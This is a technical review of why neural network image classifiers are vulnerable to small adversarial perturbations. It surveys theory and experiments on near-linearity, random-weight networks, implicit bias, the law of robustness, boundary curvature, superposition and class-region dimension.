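At (1, 1) the units output 3 and 1, so the score f is 2. Both units are on, so f equals −x₁ + 3x₂ near this point and its gradient is (−1, 3). The margin formula for linear classifiers then gives an L2 distance to the boundary of 2/√10, about 0.63. The step (0.2, −0.6) has that length and leads to (1.2, 0.4), where both units output 2 and the score is zero.

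In a large network, some units switch on or off during almost any step, so the linear prediction is only approximate. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) uses the fact that, for a step of length r, the error is at most r times the largest change in the gradient within a distance r of the input. Let f(x) be the score at the input x, and let G be the length of the gradient there. If the gradient changes by less than G/2 within a distance of 2|f(x)|/G, a step of that length in the direction that initially moves the score toward zero fastest is certain to flip the answer.

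The inequality also limits how much an attacker can change the score. If the gradient changes by at most c within a distance r, a step of length r can change the score by at most r(G + c). With a score of 2, G = 1 and c = 0.1, no perturbation of length up to 1.5 can change the predicted class, because it changes the score by at most 1.65. With c = 1, the bound would be 3, which is more than the score, so the class could no longer be guaranteed. Near-linearity therefore protects a network whose gradient is small relative to its score, even though it makes a steep network easy to attack.

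It also explains why a single gradient step finds errors. As Montanari and Wu (2022) point out in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, concentration of measure (isoperimetry) can explain why errors are close to most inputs, but not why one step is enough to find them.

### Networks with random weights

Training usually starts from random weights. Suppose a linear score has d Gaussian weights, each with mean 0 and variance 1/d, and the input has length √d. The score is then a standard Gaussian variable and the weight vector has length about 1, so the median distance from the input to the boundary is about 0.67. In 10,000 dimensions, the input has length 100, and an attack of length 0.67 changes a typical coordinate by less than 0.01.

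*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proved that random networks with one hidden layer behave much like linear classifiers. With ReLUs, the typical score and the length of the gradient both shrink by a factor of about √2, so the median distance to the boundary is still about 0.67. With smooth units, the gradient changes by only about 1/√d per unit of distance, ignoring constants and logarithms, or 1% in 10,000 dimensions. The network can be very nonlinear over distances comparable to √d, but it is nearly linear over the distance of about 1 that an attacker has to move.

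An attacker can fool a ReLU network on different inputs by perturbing them in the same direction, without computing the gradient at each input. This direction is the sum of the hidden units' weight vectors, each multiplied by the unit's output weight. The worst perturbation of a linear classifier can also be reused across inputs.

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) had already proved a similar result for networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. Bartlett and colleagues extended it to networks with any fixed number of layers and a broad range of widths, and Montanari and Wu removed the upper limit on width. Their proof requires the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in every direction around the input.

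Proofs for convolutional networks took longer, because these networks use the same weights at every position in an image and so have far less randomness. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proved that small adversarial perturbations exist but gave no method for finding them. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that one gradient step finds even smaller ones. The table omits constants and uses d for the number of input coordinates, except in Daniely's result, where c is the number of channels at each position.

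| Result | Random networks covered | L2 length of the perturbation | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU, each layer much narrower than the last | ‖x‖/√d, times logarithmic factors | Many small gradient steps |
| Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues | One hidden layer, width below exponential in d | ‖x‖/√d | One gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU, fixed depth, no exponential gaps between widths | ‖x‖/√d | One gradient step |
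| Montanari and Wu | Fixed depth, any large width, most kinds of unit | ‖x‖/√d, times a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly | One gradient step |
| Daniely | Convolutional | ‖x‖/√c at most | None given |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, smooth units, fixed depth | ‖x‖/√d | One gradient step |

For an input with 1,024 positions and 100 channels, Daniely's general result guarantees an adversarial perturbation about a tenth as long as the input, or about a hundredth as long for typical inputs. Daniely and Mehalel's result guarantees one about 1/320 as long. No result of this kind can do much better, because fooling even a random linear classifier takes perturbations of about that size. But Daniely and Mehalel's theorem assumes that the number of channels doesn't grow much from layer to layer and is large compared with the logarithm of the number of positions. The first layer of an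 image network fits both assumptions poorly, because it often turns 3 color channels into 64.

The constant in Bartlett and colleagues' theorem grows exponentially with the number of layers. They also proved that if the depth grows like a suitable power of d, a random ReLU network can compute a function so close to constant that it has no adversarial examples.

Daniely and Schacham stress that these theorems attribute adversarial examples to the network rather than the data, since they hold even for tasks on which some other classifier is robust. This is an advantage over the inevitability theorems, which make it hard to explain why people aren't fooled. But a random network hasn't been trained, so any correct answer that the attack flips was correct only by chance. The theorems describe networks at the start of training, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks stay nearly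 linear once trained.

### Gradient size and the number of pixels

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that an L-infinity attacker's influence grows in proportion to the number of coordinates if the average weight size stays the same. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) corrected this for networks at the start of training in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. The standard way to initialize a unit with d inputs gives each weight a variance proportional to 1/d, which keeps signals at a steady size from layer to layer. A typical weight then has size 1/√d. The sizes of all d weights add up to about √d, so changing every coordinate by ε can shift the output by about ε√d.

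Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, at initialization, the attacker's influence grows at the same rate, as the square root of the number of input coordinates, for almost all commonly used feedforward architectures, including convolutional ones. Enlarging an image from 32 to 224 pixels a side multiplies the number of coordinates by 49 and the attacker's influence by 7.

This seems to conflict with Tanay and Griffin's pixel-repetition argument, but they repeated each weight along with its pixel, so the score grew as fast as the attacker's influence on it. Random weights are unrelated to the image, so their contributions to the score mostly cancel, but an attacker can still choose a change to the image that makes the contributions add up. So whether larger images make a trained network more fragile depends on how far training has replaced the random initial weights with ones related to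 the image.

In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments, networks' vulnerability still depended on input dimension after ordinary training. With adversarial training, this dependence weakened as the regularization got stronger and eventually vanished. This fits Shafahi and colleagues' results on enlarged digits, where robustness grew in step with image size for adversarially trained networks but not for ordinary ones.

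Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that continuing to train after the loss had reached its minimum could raise test accuracy slightly, while making gradients much larger and the network much less robust. Gradient sizes also differed greatly between training and test images. They suggest that away from its training data, a network's gradients may revert to being like those it had before training.

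Adversarial training penalizes large loss gradients fairly directly. Suppose half the training loss comes from clean inputs and half from inputs that an attacker has moved by ε in the worst direction. For small ε, this is the same as training on the clean loss plus a penalty of ε/2 times the dual norm of its gradient with respect to the input.

### Which networks does gradient descent find?

A small experiment by Daniely and Schacham suggests that the distances in the random-weight theorems can still hold after training. They trained networks with two to eight layers to tell odd digits from even ones, using images scaled to length 28, so that ‖x‖/√d was 1. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example a few units away, or around a tenth of the image's length. This is not far from the 8% that made Fawzi and colleagues' linear classifier misclassify 4s and 5s.

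Proofs about trained networks use the implicit bias of gradient descent, which for linear models leads to the separator with the largest L2 margin. For example, a training set might have 100 inputs in 10,000 dimensions, each of length 100 and all perpendicular to each other, with half labeled +1 and half −1. The weights of the largest-margin separator are then proportional to the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label. Any two inputs are about 141 apart, but every input is exactly 10 from the separator's boundary.

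A network with one hidden unit per training example can do much better. Unit i outputs max(0, xᵢ·x/10,000 − ½), and the network adds this output if example i has label +1 and subtracts it if the label is −1. A perturbation shorter than 50 leaves a training input's own unit on and all the others off, so the network still classifies the input correctly.

Gradient descent doesn't find this network. In 2022, Gal Vardi, Gilad Yehudai and Ohad Shamir studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They assumed that the trained network classifies every training example correctly. Perturbations far smaller than √d can then change its classifications, although networks exist that withstand perturbations proportional to √d. As Montanari and Wu describe it, the result covers up to about √d training examples, which is 100 here.

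The reason lies in the weights that training produces. If a hidden unit raises the score, its incoming weights are a sum of training inputs, with positive coefficients for class +1 and negative ones for class −1. If it lowers the score, the signs are reversed. An attacker can subtract a small multiple of every class +1 example from the input and add the same multiple of every class −1 example. If the examples are perpendicular, this lowers the input to every unit that raises the score and raises the input to every unit that lowers it. These changes all lower the score, so their effects add up, as the terms of a dot product do under a worst-case perturbation. The attacker can use the same direction for every input of a class.

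*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei and colleagues, 2023) studies data that forms clusters whose centers are nearly perpendicular. It shows that gradient flow then leads to ReLU networks that classify new inputs well, even with far more weights than training examples, yet small perturbations still fool them. Because these networks classify new inputs well, their fragility on this data can't be explained by memorization of a few unrelated points. Robust networks exist for this data too. The attacker's advantage grows with the number of clusters instead of the number of examples.

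Later papers consider data that fills only some of the available dimensions. Odelia Melamed and colleagues showed in 2023 that trained networks with one hidden layer have adversarial examples on such data. As in Bortolussi and Sanguinetti's account of logistic regression, the cause is random initial weights that training never changes. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) treats attacks within the data's own directions separately from attacks perpendicular to them, and uses the same argument about units that push in opposite directions.

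These are the clearest proofs that ordinary training can cause fragility when neither the data nor the architecture requires it, but their assumptions are narrow. CIFAR-10, for example, has 50,000 training images, far more than the square root of its input dimension (√3,072 ≈ 55), and its classes are not a few nearly perpendicular clusters.

### How many weights does a smooth fit need?

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021 that a network with too few weights has to be steep somewhere if it fits noisy training data. The Lipschitz constant L of a network is the most its score can change per unit of L2 distance. For n training inputs of length about 1 in d dimensions and a network with p weights, their law of robustness states that, ignoring constants and logarithms,

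L ≥ √(nd/p)

Merely fitting n labels takes about n weights. Fitting them with a Lipschitz constant that doesn't grow takes about nd.

The proof uses concentration of measure. A function with a small Lipschitz constant L has nearly the same value at almost every input. At a random input, it differs from its average by a given amount with probability about e^(−d/L²). To fit noisy labels, it must differ by that much at a large share of n independent inputs, which has probability about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p weights can represent only about e^p noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L².

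The example with 100 perpendicular inputs shows how the law applies to a small model and a large one. We first rescale the inputs to length 1. A linear classifier has 10,000 weights, so the law gives a limit of 10, and the largest-margin separator with scores of ±1 has a weight vector of exactly that length. The robust network has 100 hidden units with 10,000 weights each, for a total of nd = 1,000,000. The limit is then 1, and the network's slope near each training input is 2.

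The law assumes noisy labels, weights that aren't extremely large, and inputs that are as concentrated as a Gaussian or a sphere. It also gives only a necessary condition for robustness, so a large network trained by gradient descent can still be fragile. For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million and a ResNet-50 has about 24 million weights, so the limit is around 2.5. If we instead use the 10 or so effective dimensions that Salvatore and colleagues measured for each class, nd is only 500,000, and the ResNet is far larger than the law requires. Model size may still matter on harder datasets, but it can't explain why two networks with the same architecture differ greatly in robustness.

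### More linear and more robust

Adversarial training makes networks more linear and less fragile, the opposite of what we would expect if excessive linearity caused adversarial examples. Paiton and colleagues measured this in CIFAR-10 networks of two architectures, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16. For each architecture, they compared a network with ordinary training to one with adversarial training at an L2 budget of 0.5. They used smooth units for the curvature measurements because the boundary of a ReLU network has sharp creases where curvature is undefined.

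The principal curvatures at a point on the boundary describe how fast the boundary bends away from a flat plane in each direction. Paiton and colleagues computed them for 50 test images, at boundary points on the way to adversarial examples and on the way to other test images. Adversarial training flattened the boundary in both places, and more strongly near the images. The difference was large in the directions that attacks use and much smaller in random directions, so a study that sampled only random directions could have missed most of it.

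They also measured accuracy along the perpendicular directions in which they had searched for the boundary. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy against an attacker who can move only along the first direction found, or only along the tenth.

| L2 length | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
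|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 17.3% |

If the boundaries were flat, there would be at most nine such directions, but moving 0.5 units along the tenth fools the ordinary network on every image. The adversarially trained network isn't truly linear either, since moving 2 units along its tenth direction fools it on most images. The distance to the boundary changes smoothly between these directions, which is evidence against an early suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets.

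The ordinary network's boundary tended to curve away from the image on average. Random noise spreads over all directions, so its effect depends on this average curvature, and a boundary that curves away should make it less effective. Yet in Sutton and colleagues' experiment, random noise fooled networks far more often than a flat boundary would allow. If their networks had similar boundaries, the more likely explanation is that their attack overestimated the distance to the nearest error.

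The study's search gives only upper bounds on distance, and its curvature results for the larger architecture come from just 10 images. Adversarial training also changes both gradient size and curvature, so comparing networks trained with and without it can't separate the effects of the two. Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had tested curvature more directly in 2019 by penalizing it during training, which also made networks more robust.

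The inequality for near-linear functions explains why flatness can help. A small gradient at an input protects the surrounding region only if the gradient stays small there. If it doesn't, an attack that takes several steps and recomputes the gradient at each one can still succeed. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues recount that networks trained against single-step attacks resisted those attacks but were still fooled by multi-step ones. Training against the multi-step attacks worked better.

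Goodfellow and colleagues were therefore right that near-linear behavior makes attacks easy to find, as the random-weight theorems confirm. But trained networks are vulnerable because their gradients, measured in the dual norm, are too large relative to their scores. A network can fix this while becoming more linear, so "too linear" is a poor description of the problem.

### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

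The usual benchmark allows L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255 and measures accuracy under AutoAttack. Schmidt and colleagues' 2018 network correctly classified about 47% of test images under an earlier attack. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% under AutoAttack with larger networks and large amounts of synthetic training data. Later that year, Sajjad Amini and colleagues reached about 75% by making a trained network insensitive to small fluctuations in its internal features. The record in 2026 is therefore at least 75%, while the best networks correctly classify well over 99% of unaltered images.

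Part of this gap may be impossible to close. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted trends to their results and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% no matter how much computing power went into training. They estimated that human accuracy on the attacked images would also level off near 90%, because some perturbations within the budget change what the picture shows.

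## Does the way networks represent features explain their fragility?

The way networks represent features explains part of their fragility. Overlap between the features inside a network can create adversarial examples, and in small models it clearly does. But linear classifiers are fragile too, and they have no hidden features to overlap. Two other accounts attribute networks' fragility to relying on too few directions of the input, or to confidently assigning a class to too many inputs. Both are based on measurements that depend heavily on how close the decision boundary already is to the inputs.

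### How overlapping features interfere

Researchers often model a hidden layer's activations as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present in the input. A layer with 20 units has at most 20 mutually perpendicular directions, so if it represents 100 features, some of their directions must overlap. Researchers call this superposition. It works because features are sparse, meaning most are absent from any one input.

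Suppose all 100 directions have length 1. The network measures how strongly a feature is present by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction. Every other feature adds its own strength times its overlap with the target, which is the dot product of their directions. With 100 directions in 20 dimensions, the typical overlap is at least about 0.2. If five other features are present at a strength of 0.5, each adds or subtracts about 0.1. These contributions partly cancel, leaving interference of about 0.22, which the network can remove with a bias of −0.3 followed by a ReLU.

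Now an attacker changes each of the other 99 features by 0.05, raising those that overlap positively with the target and lowering the rest. The contributions are all positive and add up to 99 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.99. After the bias is included, the network's output for the target feature is about 0.7, even though the attacker did not change that feature.

This is the dot-product effect from linear classifiers, with the overlaps as weights. If the directions are spread evenly, a feature's squared overlaps, including its overlap of 1 with itself, add up to 100/20 = 5, the number of features per dimension. An L2 attacker can therefore shift the reading √5 (about 2.2) times as far as in a layer without overlap.

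### Toy models and ResNets

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) found that, as superposition formed, small models became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples. Vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension, as expected from the algebra.

Gorton and Lewis extended this work in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Their model compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs them. They trained 30 versions, varying how often each feature appears from every input to one input in ten, because rarer features lead to more superposition. Models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to an attack with an L2 norm one tenth that of the average input, but vulnerability dipped where features formed opposite pairs. Activating one feature in a pair pushes the other below zero,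 and the ReLU sets that negative value to zero.

In a test of the reverse direction, adversarial training made the models less vulnerable and lowered the number of features per dimension. This is the more informative result because the algebra doesn't guarantee it. However, it doesn't show whether training reduced the overlap directly or discarded features.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) argues for the second reading, that adversarial training removes non-robust features and superposition falls because fewer features are left to represent. Elimadi gave the same model 30 strong features, with values up to 6, and 70 weak ones, with values up to 0.2. Adversarial training discarded all 70 weak features and none of the strong ones at all four sparsity levels tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at the two highest levels. But the design makes this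 outcome easy to get, because the attack budget is about 1, five times the largest weak-feature value, so an attacker can erase or fake any weak feature.

The true features of real networks are unknown, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary. They compared ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of entries allowed per image, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign that those networks had less superposition.

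Attacks also activated more dictionary entries. In the last stage of the network, a multi-step attack raised the average number of active entries from 126 to 351, but a single-step attack raised it only to 128.

### Can anyone measure superposition?

Gorton and Lewis compute features per dimension by adding up the squared weights and dividing by the number of hidden units. This counts features correctly only if every represented feature has a direction of length 1, which is roughly true in the toy model because it uses the same weights to compress and to reconstruct. In an ordinary ReLU network, doubling one layer's weights and biases and halving the next layer's weights changes no predictions, but it quadruples the measure for the first layer. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) gives this dependence on scale as one reason to look for another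 measure.

Autoencoder loss has a different problem, which is that it would also fall if fewer features were active. Gorton and Lewis write that they can't think of anything except reduced superposition that would lower it. But suppose one layer has 8 perpendicular features that are always active, and another has 30. Neither has superposition, yet an autoencoder limited to 8 entries per input can rebuild the first perfectly but not the second.

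Bereska and colleagues count features by how evenly an autoencoder's activity is spread over its entries. They take each entry's share of the total activity and compute the exponential of the entropy of these shares. Two entries with equal shares count as 2 features, and two with shares of 90% and 10% count as 1.4.

By this count, adversarial training doesn't consistently reduce superposition. The number of features rose by up to 100% on tasks with two classes and fell by up to 60% on tasks with ten. Wide networks tended to gain features, while narrow ones tended to lose them.

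The feature count depends on the autoencoder's settings, and with a weak sparsity penalty it keeps growing as the dictionary gets larger. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing only networks measured in the same way. Even so, if some networks become more robust while representing more features per unit, less superposition can't be a general requirement for robustness.

### Predicting attacks from the overlaps

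In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) avoid the measurement problem by building a task with known features. Each input lists the evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. A linear network has to pass this information through fewer hidden units than there are classes.

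Suppose a network with two hidden units represents four classes by giving classes 1 and 3 opposite directions, and classes 2 and 4 opposite directions. If xᵢ is the evidence for class i, the score for class 1 is x₁ − x₃ and the score for class 2 is x₂ − x₄. When the evidence is (0.6, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1), these scores are 0.5 and 0.4, and the network correctly answers class 1. If an attacker raises x₃ to 0.16 and lowers x₄ to 0.04, the scores become 0.44 and 0.46, and the network answers class 2, even though the evidence for classes 1 and 2 hasn't changed.

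This is a consistent attack like those on learned linear classifiers. The true comparison between the two classes is x₁ − x₂, but the network uses x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + x₄, and these weights are 45 degrees apart. In a learned linear classifier, the angle between the true and learned weights came from limited data or a poor estimator. Here the shortage of hidden units makes it unavoidable.

When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many hidden units as classes, they found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts. When they kept the number of hidden units fixed and added classes, robust accuracy fell steadily. These experiments are the best evidence that superposition can cause fragility, because they changed the amount of superposition directly and recomputed the true class after every attack.

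They also derived the best L2 attack. To raise class t above class s, this attack changes each input in proportion to the overlap between that input's direction and w_t − w_s, where w_t and w_s are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. Attacks found by gradient search had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the derived attack. This match is weaker evidence for the superposition explanation than it appears, because Hölder's inequality gives the best attack on any linear network, with or without superposition, and a competent search should find it.

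In the transfer experiments, when the evidence for each class appeared independently, networks trained from different random starts arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When classes tended to appear together in a fixed cyclic pattern, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred. Rotating the whole hidden layer doesn't change how the classes overlap, so two networks can have different weights and still be most vulnerable to the same attacks.

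Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer just before the output. An attack that makes the model classify a truck as a car also shifts the scores of the other classes. The researchers tested whether the overlaps between features predict these shifts. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with 2 units in the narrow layer and 0.16 with 10.

Part of this drop is unrelated to what the attack exploits, because even a random movement that favors the target class has an average cosine with the predicted direction of 0.64 in 2 dimensions, compared with 0.26 in 10. The 2-unit network was also a poor classifier, with 59% accuracy compared with 89% for the 10-unit network.

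Without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that regularization may therefore create vulnerabilities. But the correlation measures only the pattern of an attack, not how small the attack can be.

They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. Learned linear classifiers confirm the second point, because they have no hidden layer and are still vulnerable to consistent attacks.

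### Feature compression

Gao and colleagues attribute a network's fragility to the direction of input change it responds to. They compare the network with a classifier that assigns each input the class of the nearest example. To fool that classifier, an attacker must move an input at least half the distance to an example of another class. The network is instead most sensitive to changes along the gradient of the difference between the two class scores.

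Suppose this gradient is at an angle θ to the line between the two examples, and its length stays about the same. An attacker who follows the gradient then needs to go only cos θ times as far as one who follows the line. Gao and colleagues call cos θ the compression ratio, because the network uses only a compressed part of the difference between the examples. The same cosine appears in Tanay and Griffin's formula for a tilted boundary, but here it is applied to individual inputs.

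The tests on trained networks are small. For MNIST, Gao and colleagues took five images of 7s and erased part of each upper stroke until a network classified the image as a 1. At the original images, the cosines were between 0.22 and 0.33. The perturbation needed to fool the network was 25% to 82% of half the distance between the original and edited images, and in four cases it was more than twice what the cosine predicts. A version of the prediction that follows the gradient along the whole line between the two images came close in four of the five cases. For four ImageNet photographs of springer spaniels, the perturbation needed was 6% to 8% of half the distance to the nearest Afghan hound, compared with a predicted 3% to 8%.

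A classifier can rely on few directions and still be robust. Every two-class linear classifier relies on just one, because it reduces its input to a single number, yet on some Gaussian data no classifier of any kind is more robust than a linear one. Robustness depends on the angle between the direction the classifier uses and the direction that best separates the classes.

The nearest-example classifier is also a questionable standard for photographs. The photograph with the closest pixel values often shows a different kind of object, so this classifier would often be wrong, even though it would be hard to fool.

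### The dimension of a class region

Salvatore and colleagues look at all the inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. To sample this region, they start with uniform random noise and follow the gradient until the confidence passes 90%. They then measure the variance of the samples in each direction and compute the participation ratio,

(sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

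On CIFAR-10, this measure equals 3,072 if the samples vary equally in every direction and 1 if they vary in only one. It gave the earlier figures of about 3,060 for an ordinary network and 10 for real images of a class. A second estimate, based on the distances between neighboring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for real images.

Across 18 networks, the dimension of the class regions fell as robust accuracy rose, reaching about 250 in the most robust networks. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region filling nearly every dimension must be close to any image. They conclude that networks can't become fully robust until their class regions are about as low-dimensional as the real classes.

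Linear classifiers are a good test of this argument because their class regions are half-spaces, which are full-dimensional whatever the margin. As described in the discussion of concentration, the rule that splits the cube of possible CIFAR-10 images at x₁ = ½ withstands an L-infinity attack of 8/255 on 94% of uniformly distributed inputs. A rule that checks whether the average of all the values is above ½ withstands the same attack on fewer than one in 100 million. Yet the class regions of both rules have a participation ratio between 3,071 and 3,072, so the dimension gives no information about robustness for linear classifiers.

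Salvatore and colleagues' own simplified model represents a class region as an ellipsoid, and there too, high dimension doesn't bring the region close enough to a random point. The squared distance from the point to the ellipsoid is about 500 if the ellipsoid is low-dimensional and about 50 if it extends in all 3,072 dimensions. A squared distance of 50 is an L2 distance of about 7, four times the largest L2 distance that an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows. The size and position of a region matter as well as its dimension.

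### What the sampling method measures

Every sample starts as noise that varies equally in all 3,072 dimensions. If small changes are enough to bring a network to 90% confidence, the samples are still mostly noise when the search stops. Consistent with this, Salvatore and colleagues found that samples from ordinary networks had the flat frequency spectrum of white noise. Their variance in most directions was close to 0.1, compared with 1/12 (about 0.083) for uniform noise.

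The distance that samples move can greatly change the participation ratio, even if the directions of movement stay the same. Suppose each sample is uniform noise plus an independent random movement within a fixed set of 100 directions. If the movement has an average squared length of 1, the participation ratio is 3,071. If the average squared length is 400, the ratio is 255.

The measured dimension can therefore fall simply because a network is harder to push to high confidence. Salvatore and colleagues also found that noise has to move farther to reach lower-dimensional regions, which they treat as a successful prediction. But the sampling method would produce some of that pattern by itself.

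The results for CLIP raise a similar concern. The region for "a photo of a bedroom" had a dimension above 135,000 out of 150,528, and so did the region for a string of gibberish. A region included only inputs that scored at least 0.6 for similarity to the text, but real photographs that match a simple description score only about 0.3. The sampled regions therefore leave out most of the photographs the text describes.

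An earlier paper with two of the same authors, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), found a different trend using another method. The method searches random flat slices of the input space for inputs that a network confidently assigns to a given class. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so if slices need about 50 dimensions before they usually contain such an input, the region of these inputs has dimension 3,072 − 50 = 3,022. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, every class region again had more than 3,000 dimensions. But networks that were more accurate, or more robust to corrupted data, had higher-dimensional regions. Resisting corruption isn't the same as resisting an attacker, so the two papers don't directly contradict each other, but they show that the link between dimension and robustness depends on how researchers define both.

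Searches within slices also confound dimension with distance. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) showed in *Robustness of classifiers* that, for a linear classifier, a random m-dimensional slice of a d-dimensional input space meets the boundary at about √(d/m) times the shortest distance, or margin. In 3,072 dimensions, that is about 55 times the margin for a line and 10 times for a 31-dimensional slice. Since pixel values are limited, a search within a low-dimensional slice may succeed only if the margin is small.

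### Does lower dimension make a network robust?

A correlation across 18 networks can't show that lower dimension causes robustness. Adversarial training also shrinks gradients, flattens boundaries and changes which features a network uses, and any of these could affect both dimension and robustness. Salvatore and colleagues didn't vary the dimension on its own and measure robustness, and none of the 18 networks had been trained to reduce the dimension.

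Considerable robustness seems possible without much reduction in dimension. One network had a robust accuracy of 43%, compared with 0% for an ordinary network, yet the dimensions of its class regions ranged from 1,397 to 3,016.

People seem to recognize samples from low-dimensional regions more easily. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the regions for horse, dog and deer had dimensions of 140, 133 and 80, and the search turned noise into pictures that looked like those animals. Samples from high-dimensional regions still looked like noise, although the networks classified them with at least 90% confidence. Robust accuracy doesn't measure this separate failure, because it tests only attacks that stay close to real photographs.
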